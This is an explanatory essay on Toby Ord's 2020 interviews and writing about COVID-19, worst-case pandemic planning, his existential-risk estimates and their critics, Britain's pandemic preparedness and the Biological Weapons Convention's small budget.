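# Toby Ord on COVID-19 and worst-case thinking about pandemics, 2020

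## What did Toby Ord publish and say about COVID-19 in 2020?

Toby Ord is an Australian moral philosopher who in 2020 was a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects. His early work was on global poverty, and in 2009 he founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. His book *The Precipice* went on sale in Britain on 5 March 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading across Europe, and in the United States on 24 March. Over the next few months, journalists and podcasters asked him how the pandemic related to the book's subject, catastrophes far worse than COVID-19.

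That subject is existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could never recover. Ord credits the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, the institute's founding director. Asked for a one-sentence definition in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast episode that shares the book's title, he defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. This definition also covers a permanent dystopia, such as a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow.

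Ord defines an existential catastrophe as permanent, so a disaster can kill a great many people without being one. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, much lower than the one in two that the Cambridge cosmologist Martin Rees gave in 2003 for a collapse of civilisation. Ord explained to Lofthouse (2020), in *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, an article for Oxford's alumni, that Rees was including collapses from which civilisation might recover. Ord also dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come well before the deaths. For an asteroid, he said in Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), a podcast episode from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that point would be the last moment at which a deflection mission could have launched.

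### A book finished before the pandemic

Ord did not write *The Precipice* in response to COVID-19. The publisher's final-pass file is stamped 26 February 2020, two weeks before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, and by that stage it is too late for an author to do much more than edit sentences. Ord was already giving interviews about the book. Malik (2020), in *Stuck@Om with Toby Ord, author of The Precipice*, released a conversation on 28 April that was recorded in early February, and its outline includes a segment on where the coronavirus fits among earlier pandemics. When Wiblin and colleagues interviewed Ord, Koehler described the book as just finished, and Wiblin said the new coronavirus was all over the news that week.

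Ord's *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics* (2020), a long Guardian article dated 6 March, linked his name to the pandemic more directly than any other text. Worst-case thinking here means judging a kind of threat by the most severe outcome it could plausibly produce, as well as by the typical one. The Future of Humanity Institute announced the article as an edited extract from the book, though its first-quarter update (Future of Humanity Institute, 2020) lists it simply as an article by Ord. Lofthouse wrote that the newspaper had printed a chunk of the book verbatim. That may be a little strong, because the institute says the article discusses COVID-19 alongside earlier pandemics, so Ord or his editors had probably adapted the extract to the news.

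The article's core argument, that societies should prepare for pandemics much worse than those they have recently seen, was in place before it was clear how COVID-19 would unfold. Ord was therefore not generalising from the headlines, but he also could not use the course of the pandemic as evidence. His views on COVID-19 itself appear in the interviews.

According to Wiblin and colleagues, the extract was the most-read article in the Guardian's US edition on the day of the book's launch. They give no readership figure, and their outlet, 80,000 Hours, was friendly to Ord, who had been a trustee since its foundation. The dates also differ by a day, as the book came out on 5 March and the article is dated 6 March. Still, there is no reason to doubt that many people read it, in a week when Wiblin described the public mood about COVID-19 as "serious panic".

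### The interviews, March to May

The 80,000 Hours episode, published on 7 March, is more than three hours long and spends about ten minutes on biological threats. Wiblin suggested that listeners worried about COVID-19 might skip to that part, which was mostly about history and biotechnology. Asked how bad pandemics had been, Ord talked about the Black Death, the diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas and the 1918 influenza, and then moved on to engineered pandemics, which are caused by pathogens that people have made more dangerous.

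By 25 March, when Axios published *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, Ord was talking about the new disease directly. The reporter had first spoken to him in early March and did so again the week before publication, when much of the world was in crisis. Ord explained the lack of preparation by saying that humanity learns mostly by trial and error, which works only while people "can still feel the sting of the last error". For political purposes, he said, that lasts a couple of election cycles or at most a few generations. A once-in-a-century event is too rare for this, so the political will to keep paying for defences fades.

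In the Future of Life Institute episode, released on 1 April, Ord questioned how natural COVID-19 was. He said that the virus had got into humanity through some kind of human action and that aeroplanes had then carried it between continents faster than any disease could have travelled for most of human history, so the pandemic was "not exactly natural". He was not suggesting that anyone had made the virus. In RNZ's *Toby Ord* (2020), an interview with New Zealand's public broadcaster in May, he said that human activity both increases the number of new pandemics and helps them spread. This matters to him because much of his confidence about natural dangers rests on humanity's long record of surviving them, and that record is a weaker guide where people have changed the conditions.

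Lofthouse published his article on 2 April, but he had met Ord earlier in the pandemic. The café where they talked was still open, and a portrait of Ord accompanying the article is dated 9 March. They largely avoided discussing the pandemic, but Ord did say that better regulation of live animal markets would be an obvious outcome if the virus had crossed into humans at one.

Ord's *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom* (2020), a long talk that the website Edge published on 6 April, makes a general case for foresight and never mentions COVID-19. People normally recover from a catastrophe, learn from it and build something sturdier, but nobody could do that after an existential catastrophe, so humanity has to avoid every one of them at the first attempt. The omission of COVID-19 at the height of the first wave suggests that Ord's argument depended little on the pandemic.

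In its notes to *Toby Ord on existential risk, Donald Trump, and thinking in probabilities* (2020), a podcast episode of 9 April, Vox presented the pandemic as a reminder that "tail risk is real", tail risk being the small chance of an extreme outcome. Vox also mistakenly described Ord's one in six as the chance of humanity "going completely extinct" this century. His figure also covers unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia.

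His most practical remarks are in Gronlund's *Toby Ord* (2020), a page of short answers that the Future of Life Institute published on 13 April. He listed the obvious gaps in the European and American response (protective equipment, ventilators, spare hospital capacity), then argued that the period before an outbreak and the first days of one deserved more thought. He said that strong early action against COVID-19 would have been worth trillions of dollars, "far more than would have seemed reasonable ...".

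After giving interviews earlier in the year, Ord published an opinion piece in October, and the New Yorker ran a profile of him in November. He also contributed *Existential risks to humanity* (2020) to that year's Human Development Report, the United Nations' survey of living standards and opportunity worldwide.

### His verdict on COVID-19

In AlterNet's April 2020 interview *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, Ord said the pandemic "seems to be the biggest global crisis since World War II". He did not think it threatened humanity's existence.

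That second judgement reached the public mainly through journalists' paraphrases. The Axios reporter wrote that "COVID-19 isn't a plausible existential threat", attributing the view to Ord without quoting him. AlterNet also paraphrased him, giving as the reason that most people survive the infection. The paraphrases are almost certainly accurate, because Ord told the Future of Life Institute that neither the Black Death nor the 1918 influenza "really posed an existential risk", and COVID-19 was far less deadly than either. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and may have killed one in ten worldwide, but European civilisation did not collapse.

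Ord repeatedly said that experts had seen COVID-19 coming. He told Axios that events like it "were predicted by experts". He told Lofthouse that the risk "was well understood", but that governments and publics ignored the change in behaviour it called for, and then ignored the virus itself in almost every country where it took hold. He was most explicit with Gronlund, saying the failure was in "not listening to the predictions we do have", though he conceded in the same answer that such events can be very hard to predict. The two statements are consistent if "predicted" means that experts foresaw this type of event, which is a weaker claim than the word may suggest. Epidemiologists had warned for years that a new respiratory virus could cause a pandemic, and governments could have acted on that without knowing the year or the pathogen.

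In the Oxford article, Lofthouse writes that the pandemic "is more akin to a warning shot" than to the catastrophes that preoccupy Ord. This is the interviewer's wording rather than a quotation from Ord, and "warning shot" here means a smaller catastrophe that could prompt people to prevent a larger one. Ord told AlterNet that society would acquire "a kind of immunity", because people would remember the event, and what they had got wrong, very strongly for the next twenty years or so.

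The two images are similar, but immunity wears off, and Ord had just told Axios that this kind of forgetting was why the world was unprepared. He also didn't assume that people would remember the right things. He told AlterNet that he saw "signs in both directions". Scientists had sequenced the virus and shared what they learned across borders, so countries infected later could learn from those infected first. But governments were insulting each other and closing borders, and he thought the result could as easily be an era of isolationism as a more concerted response to the next pandemic.

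### "Can Humanity Grow Up?"

Ord's fullest written reflection from later in the pandemic is *Can Humanity Grow Up?*, an opinion piece that Project Syndicate published in October and the World Economic Forum republished in November as *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*. Ord opens with COVID-19, writing that one infected animal somewhere in China had set off a chain reaction that was still reaching every corner of the planet nearly a year later. He thinks this should have surprised nobody, because pandemics have followed human contact throughout history, and he writes that each bold step towards integration brings disease. The Black Death travelled along new trade routes between Europe and Asia, smallpox crossed the Atlantic with the Europeans, and the 1918 influenza, helped by modern transport, reached six continents within months.

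Ord cites the eradication of smallpox as an example of how the same connections let people pool knowledge and cooperate on projects too large for any one country, and he does not conclude that integration was a mistake. But he argues that people count these benefits and overlook a "shadow-cost in risk", which can stay invisible for decades before the harm occurs. Misinformation, warped ideologies and hatred also spread through the connected world, and faster than disease. The historical evidence is only suggestive, because three past pandemics illustrate the pattern without testing it, and a risk that may stay hidden for decades is hard to check against any particular run of quiet years.

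The piece then turns to ethics, and Ord asks readers to take up the perspective of humanity itself, meaning the hundred billion people who have already lived, the nearly eight billion then alive and all the generations who might follow. People usually ask what they should do as individuals, and sometimes what their society or country should do. In recent centuries they have also begun to ask how the whole world should respond to a problem. Ord argues that even this global view is now too narrow, because it covers only those alive today. Since the invention of nuclear weapons, humanity has been able to destroy its entire future, and further dangers are coming, including extreme climate change and engineered pandemics more lethal and more transmissible than any natural ones. He leaves out artificial intelligence, which he elsewhere rated the largest risk.

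Ord anticipates the objection that humanity has no perspective to take because it is not a coherent agent. He admits that people disagree deeply and compete constantly, but says this is true of every collective, yet people readily speak of a company's interests or a country's priorities. The comparison only partly answers the objection, because companies have boards and countries have governments to turn interests into decisions, and humanity has no equivalent. Ord's purpose is more modest than the objection assumes, though. He wants people to ask what they could achieve together and what responsibilities they share, and those questions make sense even without anyone in charge.

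The title comes from a comparison he had already used in several of the spring interviews. A typical species lasts about a million years and humanity is about 200,000 years old, so on the scale of a single life it is an adolescent, newly strong and careless about consequences. Families and societies give adolescents room to grow while steering them away from dangers they do not yet understand. Humanity has no guardian to do this and, as he puts it, "will have to grow up fast". He finds some hope in the fact that the greatest risks come from human action, because this means people can choose to reduce them. He asks them to set aside some fraction of the gains from integration and technology to guard against the accompanying risks, but he does not say in the piece how large a fraction. In April, AlterNet had reported his view that it might be well worth countries spending 1 per cent of GDP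 on preventing existential catastrophes.

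## Why plan for pandemics far worse than COVID-19?

Ord starts from the fact that humanity has already lived through pandemics far worse than COVID-19. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the Black Death killed between 5 and 14 per cent of the world's population. The diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed up to 90 per cent of the people there, or about a tenth of humanity. He treated that figure as uncertain because nobody knows how many people lived in the Americas beforehand, and because war and colonial occupation also killed many of them. The 1918 influenza killed between 3 and 6 per cent of the world's population.

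COVID-19 killed a much smaller share of humanity than the 1918 influenza. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, gives the World Health Organization's count of over 7 million deaths by March 2024 and adds that the true number is probably far higher. Seven million is roughly 0.1% of humanity. Even if the true toll was three times that, the 1918 influenza killed at least ten times as large a share of the people then alive, and a repeat of it would now kill more than 240 million. People can think governments should plan for a pandemic of that size without believing in existential risk.

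But none of these pandemics ended civilisation, and in *The Precipice* Ord takes Europe's recovery from the plague as a reason to expect that humanity would survive the same death rates worldwide. Small populations have fared worse. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists Native American peoples whom European diseases almost wiped out, including the Western Abenaki, who lost 98 per cent of their people. Such collapses were most likely where several new diseases at once reached a people with no immunity, which is hard to imagine happening to everyone on Earth. History therefore supports planning for pandemics many times worse than COVID-19, but no recorded pandemic has threatened humanity as a whole.

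### The survival record

Ord thinks natural dangers are small mainly because of the survival-record argument: humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries, so the natural extinction risk per century must be low. If the risk is the same in every century, *r*, the chance of surviving all 2,000 is (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰⁰.

| Extinction risk per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 2 in a billion |
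| 1 in 1,000 | about 14% |
| 1 in 2,000 | about 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 82% |
| 1 in a million | about 99.8% |

If the risk were 1 per cent, humans would almost certainly not have survived this long. The calculation also covers dangers that nobody has discovered yet, which a list of known threats would miss. Ord put the upper limit at 1 in 2,000 when he spoke to Wiblin and colleagues, and at about 1 in 1,000 when he spoke to the Future of Life Institute. The choice of limit depends on how lucky we are willing to assume our ancestors were.

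As the bottom rows of the table show, humanity would probably have survived at a risk of 1 in 10,000 and almost certainly at 1 in a million, so its survival is weak evidence for either figure over the other. The argument puts an upper limit on the risk but does little to show how far below that limit the risk is.

Wiblin also worried that only survivors are around to ask the question. If humans had lived on thousands of planets and nearly all had perished, the people on the last few would still see an unbroken record of survival. Ord replied that the length of the record is still informative. If natural risk were high, almost everyone who wondered about it would live early in their species' history, and hardly anyone would live 2,000 centuries in. Koehler objected that a younger species might not yet be clever enough to wonder. Ord granted that this complicates matters, and that some theories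 of how to reason from one's own existence would cause problems for parts of the book. Other species provide a rough check. A typical species lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which corresponds to an average extinction risk from all causes of about 1 in 10,000 per century.

### Why pandemics are a special case

The argument works only if the risk has not been rising. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are no more common than they used to be, and people are harder to wipe out now that they live on every continent. But the risk from pandemics has been rising, for the reasons Ord gave when he said COVID-19 was not exactly natural.

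Other changes have made people safer. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that people can now detect a new disease in real time, sequence its genome and fight it with medicine and quarantine. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that humans are now spread much more widely than they were for about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years, when they lived only in Africa.

Ord does not claim to know whether these changes have raised or lowered the risk overall. In the book he calls the uncertainty "ultimately bad news", because people used to have a powerful argument that the risk was tiny and no longer do. He still thinks it unlikely that the risk has reached 1 per cent per century, because if it used to be below 1 in 2,000, modern life would have had to multiply it at least twentyfold. He estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic in the next hundred years.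 Most of that is the chance that a pandemic causes civilisation to collapse everywhere and people never rebuild it, since he considers extinction even less likely.

### Why engineered pandemics are different

Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30, more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones. The main reason is that someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible could try to design a pathogen for maximum deadliness. Natural diseases are under no pressure to become that deadly, because evolution favours pathogens that spread, and killing the host usually hinders spread. Ord described three sources of engineered pathogens to Wiblin and colleagues, and he weights them very differently.

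Ord attributes the smallest share of the 1 in 30 risk to laboratory accidents, because a pathogen modified for research is only somewhat worse than its wild relatives and would be unlikely to kill everyone. Some scientists deliberately make pathogens more infectious or more deadly to learn which changes to watch for in the wild. Ord's example is the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, who produced a strain of bird flu that could pass directly between mammals. Ord thinks Fouchier meant well but that the work was a very bad idea, because dangerous organisms have escaped even from laboratories with the highest safety rating. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, leaked from a British research site through a badly maintained pipe. The authorities renewed the laboratory's licence after repairs, and the virus leaked again two weeks later. SARS escaped from a Beijing institute in 2004,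 and in 2014 GlaxoSmithKline accidentally released 45 litres of concentrated polio virus into a Belgian river.

State weapons programmes worry Ord more, because their scientists are trying to make diseases much worse. The Soviet Union's programme reportedly stockpiled 20 tons of smallpox, and it accidentally caused lethal outbreaks of smallpox and anthrax. Ord acknowledges in the book that there is no evidence of any state trying to build a pathogen that would threaten all of humanity. He suggests that a government might one day want one as a deterrent, and he gave the Future of Life Institute the example of North Korea using such a weapon to make sure nobody ever invaded.

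Ord guesses that the largest share of the risk over the century comes from small groups or individuals. They are now the least capable of the three, but biotechnology is spreading fast. Ord said that students were repeating two recent breakthroughs in genetic engineering, which he thought perhaps worthy of a Nobel Prize, within a year or two of their discovery. The more people have a dangerous ability, the more likely it is that one of them wants to use it. If, for illustration, one person in ten million wanted to kill everyone, the chance of finding at least one such person among a thousand people with the means would be 1 in 10,000. The chance would be about 10 per cent among a million people and about 63 per cent among ten million. On this view the past is a poor guide, because only a tiny number of people had the means.

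The calculation makes some large assumptions. One is that skill and the wish to kill are unrelated, but Wiblin pointed out that years of scientific training may screen out unstable people. That would lower the risk today but make wider access more dangerous later. Another is that anyone with the means and the wish would succeed. The same tools are also available to the much larger number of people who develop tests, vaccines and treatments, so defences should improve along with the threat.

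### Is 1 in 30 too high?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that Ord has not justified either number. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) looks for positive arguments in the book's chapter on biology and finds mostly facts that sceptics already accept. He says Ord shows that the risk from natural pandemics is small, but not that it is as large as 1 in 10,000. He doubts that anyone would expect even one existential catastrophe if COVID-19 happened 10,000 times.

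A commenter on Thorstad's post replied that one should instead imagine 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of them far deadlier than COVID-19. That is fair, but Thorstad's main complaint still holds. The survival record cannot distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from much smaller ones, and disease seems to rarely cause extinction. He reports only one confirmed case among mammals, a species of rat on Christmas Island. If a typical species faces about a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction from all causes, that figure looks high for disease alone. Ord can reply that he is mostly counting permanent collapse, but he offers little evidence about how likely that is.

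Thorstad's case against Ord's evidence on engineered pandemics is stronger on some points than on others. He is right that laboratory escapes cannot support a figure of 1 in 30, but Ord told Wiblin and colleagues much the same thing. He also criticises Ord for listing the Soviet programme's most frightening features while leaving out its failures, and quotes a specialist who concluded that the Soviets never produced a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Cross and Carus, however, write in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?* (2025) that the programme is believed to have developed effective munitions, though a weapon can be effective in battle and still be far from able to end civilisation.

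Thorstad's best point is about the small groups that Ord fears most. Ord's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to the book, the cult killed 22 people in several chemical attacks and tried but failed to turn anthrax into a weapon. Ord says it wanted to destroy humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie agree, but Thorstad says the research record contradicts this. Whatever the cult's aims, its history mainly shows that a group with money and trained scientists could not make a biological weapon work. Ord needs to show that later groups will be able to make one that is much harder to develop, but, as Thorstad observes, Ord instead asks what would happen if they could.

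Millett and Snyder-Beattie used data on past wars, terrorist attacks and laboratory accidents to make several rough estimates of extinction risk. One uses the finding that deaths from terrorism follow a power law, meaning that attacks become rarer at a steady rate as they get larger. With biological or chemical weapons, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Extending this to attacks that kill more than 5 billion, and assuming one attack a year and a one in ten chance that an attack that large leads to extinction, gives an annual risk of 1.4 in a million, or about 1 in 7,000 over a century. This is the highest figure their models produce, and Ord's estimate is more than 200 times higher.

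Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their own models conservative and say that they omit the primary source of future risk, which is technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. They also cite an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, where the median estimate for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2 per cent. This is close to Ord's 1 in 30, but the respondents had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the answers as probably subjective and unreliable. Ord's estimate therefore resembles the opinions of people who share his concerns and is far above anything calculated from past events. Almost all of that difference comes from a forecast about technology. What amateurs will be able to do in 2085 can't be established from today's evidence, which is a reason to treat 1 in 30 as a rough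 estimate.

### Why so few have tried

Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries that have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, with no more than ten active at once. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. Only Japan used such weapons on a large scale, in China during the Second World War. They think the main reason for this limited record is that biological weapons have little military use, with moral revulsion a lesser factor. A contagious disease is especially unattractive as a weapon because nobody can control where it spreads, and they suspect that COVID-19 made this more obvious.

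They also reject the assumption that people will adopt a weapon just because technology makes it possible. Biology has advanced enormously in recent decades, but the number of state bioweapons programmes has fallen. Would-be attackers also need money, organisation and practical experience that they cannot get from published instructions.

This is good evidence against a large risk from states, and especially against Ord's suggestion about deterrence. A deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, and governments work hard to hide their biological weapons. The historical record is weaker evidence about people who want to kill indiscriminately, because they don't care whether a weapon is militarily useful, and Ord assigns the most risk to them. Cross and Carus make an exception for apocalyptic groups, though they add that exhaustive searches have found no such group today.

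### What Ord would not say in public

Ord might have had a better answer to his critics than he was willing to print. When Wiblin asked how much he had needed to hold back while writing about the worst biological threats, he said, "Quite a lot." He was concerned about information hazards, meaning true information that could help somebody do harm. Ord described sceptics who explain why no disease could kill everyone and then ask how anybody would get round the obstacles, and he hopes that nobody answers them.

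Ord accepted that "you can't just trust people" who claim to have seen frightening things. Thorstad, who is skeptical, complains that he has struggled to get anyone to tell him directly what the threat is. Both positions are reasonable. Private evidence may justify Ord's own confidence, but readers who cannot see it have no reason to raise their estimate of the risk by much because of it.

### Is worst-case thinking a good method?

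Planning around extreme outcomes faces a general objection, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised against the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle requires governments to regulate an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to cause significant harm. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. For example, allowing research on dangerous viruses could lead to a catastrophic leak, but banning it could leave the world without a vaccine when a terrible natural disease appears. Someone who looks only at the worst outcome has a reason to reject both options.

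Planners can take the worst case seriously without ignoring how likely it is. In *Paralyzing Principle*, his critique of the strong precautionary principle, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent "a small chance of complete disaster". Ord assigns probabilities to disasters and compares them, so his approach is closer to buying insurance than to following the strong principle. A 1 in 30 chance of losing 8 billion people is equivalent, on average, to about 270 million deaths over the century, not counting future generations.

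But this reply makes the probabilities matter a great deal. At 1 in 7,000, the highest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's modelled figures, the same calculation gives a little over a million deaths, fewer than COVID-19 caused. They still conclude that reducing the risk can be cost-effective, especially if future lives count. For someone who gives those lives little weight, whether existential pandemics take priority over ordinary ones depends heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate precisely. This uncertainty matters less for measures such as disease surveillance and spare hospital capacity, which help in pandemics of any size. Sunstein's objection is strongest where a precaution creates a serious danger of its own, as a ban on research might.

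### Britain's worst-case planning

Britain had been planning for a worst case for years before COVID-19, but the planning was poor. Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, found that the government's risk assessments contained just two main scenarios for new human diseases. In 2019 the "reasonable worst case" was 820,000 deaths for pandemic influenza, with half the population falling ill, and 200 deaths for any other emerging disease. Officials had based the smaller scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, so nobody planned for a new coronavirus that spread as easily as influenza. Hallett concluded that such a pandemic was foreseeable and that leaving it out was a fundamental error.

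Planners for the influenza scenario made a different mistake by taking the deaths as given and preparing to cope with them, without asking how to stop the disease from spreading. The scenario's death toll was frightening, but it did not lead them to build a system for large-scale testing and contact tracing.

Much of this supports Ord. Hallett recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios and giving less weight to likelihood, reasoning that governments should prepare for unlikely events too. If officials had asked how bad a non-influenza virus could plausibly get, as worst-case thinking requires, they would not have stopped at 200 deaths. Their influenza scenario was also mild by historical standards. It assumed that about 1.25 per cent of the population would die, well under half the lowest estimate for the share of humanity killed in the 1918 pandemic.

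Other evidence shows that knowing the worst case is not enough. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett found in the inquiry's second report that all four of the UK's governments knew early in 2020 that up to 80 per cent of people could become infected, and still did "too little, too late". Mark Sedwill, then Britain's most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that the government was slow to act because it concentrated on how likely the worst case was and too little on what was probably going to happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. His explanation counts against Ord's method. Ord's version of worst-case thinking also considers the typical outcome, but officials under pressure may not manage to do both.

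Britain has since only partly changed its approach. Replying to Hallett in January 2025, the UK Government (2025) promised to give alternative scenarios more prominence and to pilot, by 2026, a method that assesses preparedness instead of likelihood. It kept a "plausible yet challenging" worst case as the benchmark for its general emergency capabilities. By July, work on the pilot had begun with the Royal Academy of Engineering, according to a progress report (UK Government, 2025). The national risk assessment still looks only two to five years ahead, so it leaves out most of the century that concerns Ord.

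## Is the Biological Weapons Convention's budget smaller than a McDonald's, and does it matter?

The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that its annual budget is $1.4 million, less than that of the average McDonald's restaurant. Lofthouse quoted the comparison in 2020 with the dollar figure. That year Ord also told the Future of Life Institute that the budget was smaller than a typical McDonald's, and told Wiblin and colleagues that the two were about the same. He offers the comparison as a sign that governments neglect engineered pandemics, which he gives a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century.

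### The arithmetic

Hart's *Biological arms control*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, reproduces cost figures that the head of the treaty's small secretariat presented to member states in December 2017.

| Period | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 2000 | $2.9 million |
| 2001 | $1.4 million |
| 2003–05 | $0.5 million |
| 2007–10 | $0.7 million |
| 2012–15 | $1.9 million |
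| 2016 (review conference) | $2.0 million |
| 2017–20 (estimate) | $1.1 million |

The estimate for 2017–20 appears to leave out meetings of experts. In the same week, governments agreed to hold eight days of these meetings a year from 2018, so the real cost was probably higher. Ord's $1.4 million is therefore plausible, though none of the recent figures matches it exactly.

Ord's comparison is right for the sales and running costs of an average McDonald's restaurant, but not for its profit. McDonald's (2019) reported sales of about $96 billion in 2018 across all its restaurants, including franchises. The chain had around 38,000 restaurants, so the average one sold about $2.5 million of food. In the restaurants that the company ran itself, costs were 83 per cent of sales, which suggests that an average restaurant cost about $2.1 million to run. Running costs are the fairer match for a budget.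 On the same assumptions, profit was about $440,000 per restaurant, less than a third of the treaty's budget.

Ord's figure leaves out voluntary contributions. According to SIPRI, the European Union said in 2020 that it had spent close to €15 million supporting the treaty since 2006, or about €1 million a year. Most of that money has gone on helping developing countries build up their capabilities, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. Counting the EU's money would bring the treaty's budget roughly level with that of an average McDonald's, which is still embarrassingly small.

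Sources also disagree about the size of the treaty's staff. The summary that Wiblin and colleagues published with their interview gives the treaty four employees, but in the interview Wiblin wondered why a billionaire did not pay for "a fourth staff member", and Ord spoke of a guarantee of at least three. Three looks right for the core staff, since the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of States Parties* (2019) lists a chief and two political affairs officers from the treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit. Even specialist blogs have differed. In 2017 Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* described a three-person unit, while The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* put it at two.

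### What the money pays for

The treaty gets nothing from the UN's regular budget. Member states pay for its meetings in proportions based on the UN's scale of contributions, according to UNODA's *Financial Matters*.

Most of the money pays for those meetings. United Nations (2010) put the cost of servicing the 2011 meetings at about $1.25 million, out of a total of roughly $2 million that year. Translating documents accounted for $807,000 of the servicing cost, and interpreters and meeting services for another $378,000. The remainder covered the support unit and smaller items. By 2019 the meetings had settled at twelve days a year, eight for experts and four for governments.

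Between meetings, the support unit encourages more countries to join and collects the declarations about laboratories and research that members are supposed to exchange each year. In 2021, 92 countries submitted one, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, a civil-society network that reports on the talks (BWPP 2021). That was the first year more than half of the members had done so. The unit has no power to check whether the declarations are true.

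The treaty's main weakness is that it has no verification system to check whether members obey it. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative essay collection, Paxton (2024) argues that without monitoring and enforcement, it is very difficult to know what countries are doing. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the request.

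From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated over how to strengthen compliance with the convention, but they failed to agree. The convention's yearly costs fell from $2.9 million in 2000 to about half a million in 2003–05. The budget was largest during this ambitious effort, which suggests that the low spending since then mostly results from governments' failure to agree.

The budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons, indicates what verification costs. Members still owed €4.3 million, or 6.4 per cent, of their contributions for 2019 (OPCW, 2020), so the full amount was about €67 million, roughly 50 times the budget that Ord gives for the Biological Weapons Convention. The unpaid part alone was more than three times that budget. The organisation employs hundreds of people, and the International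 Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is larger still.

Ord drew the same contrast for Wiblin and colleagues, complaining that people assume biological weapons are under control because there is a convention on them, as there is for chemical and nuclear weapons. But the funding gap reflects different legal powers. Part of the chemical weapons inspectors' job is to oversee the destruction of declared weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody a comparable role.

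### The Soviet breach

The Soviet Union is Ord's main example of what can happen without inspections. It was one of the treaty's three depositaries (the states that keep its official documents), along with Britain and the United States, but it ran an enormous biological weapons programme for many years after joining. In 1979, four years after the treaty came into force, the programme accidentally caused an anthrax outbreak, and there were no treaty inspectors to send.

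Ord also told Wiblin and colleagues that "many nations" had continued their programmes in breach of the treaty, which is probably an overstatement. In the introduction to Paxton's collection, Paxton and Yassif write that most of the roughly two dozen countries that have had, or probably had, a programme had given it up by the time they joined the treaty.

Lofthouse goes further than Ord and calls the treaty "not worth the paper it's written on". That is too harsh, because nearly every country has accepted the ban and few are known to have broken it. It is harder to say how much difference the treaty made, since countries may have abandoned these weapons because they lacked military use, as Cross and Carus emphasise. A ban can even backfire. According to Wiblin and colleagues, Japan's wartime programme was a response to an earlier treaty, because the Japanese reasoned that weapons worth outlawing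 must be especially good to have.

### Why nobody simply pays for more

Ord stressed that he was no expert on why the budget stays so low, but guessed that the original treaty had fixed the number of permanent staff. He was wrong about the details, since the treaty's text doesn't mention finances, according to BWPP's *MSP report 4* (2018). Governments settled the support unit's mandate only in 2006, at one of the review conferences they hold about every five years, according to Arms Control Law's *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’*. But his practical point holds, because members decide the treaty's finances by consensus, so a single objection can block an increase.

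Ord also suspected that the treaty could not accept money from a private donor, and that a country offering to multiply the budget by ten would seem to be trying to get its own way. Governments do give extra money voluntarily, however. Besides the EU's contributions, Japan has funded a seminar on responding to biological attacks, according to UNODA's *News from 2019* (2019), and the treaty's reserve fund has received voluntary donations, according to BWPP. Ord suggested building a club of countries willing to pay whatever was needed.

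Verification is the hardest obstacle. Wiblin found it odd that the major powers had not strengthened the treaty, given that few people believed they had biological weapons programmes of their own. Paxton and Yassif note that some members do suspect each other, which is one likely reason. Another is that ordinary biology looks much like weapons work. In the same collection, Tristan Volpe argues that biotechnology falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military users both depend on it and outsiders struggle to tell their activities apart.

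Ord accepts that these technical problems are real and that governments are not simply ignoring the issue, but he thinks they should take it more seriously. He told the Future of Life Institute that countries should give the treaty responsibility for carrying out inspections.

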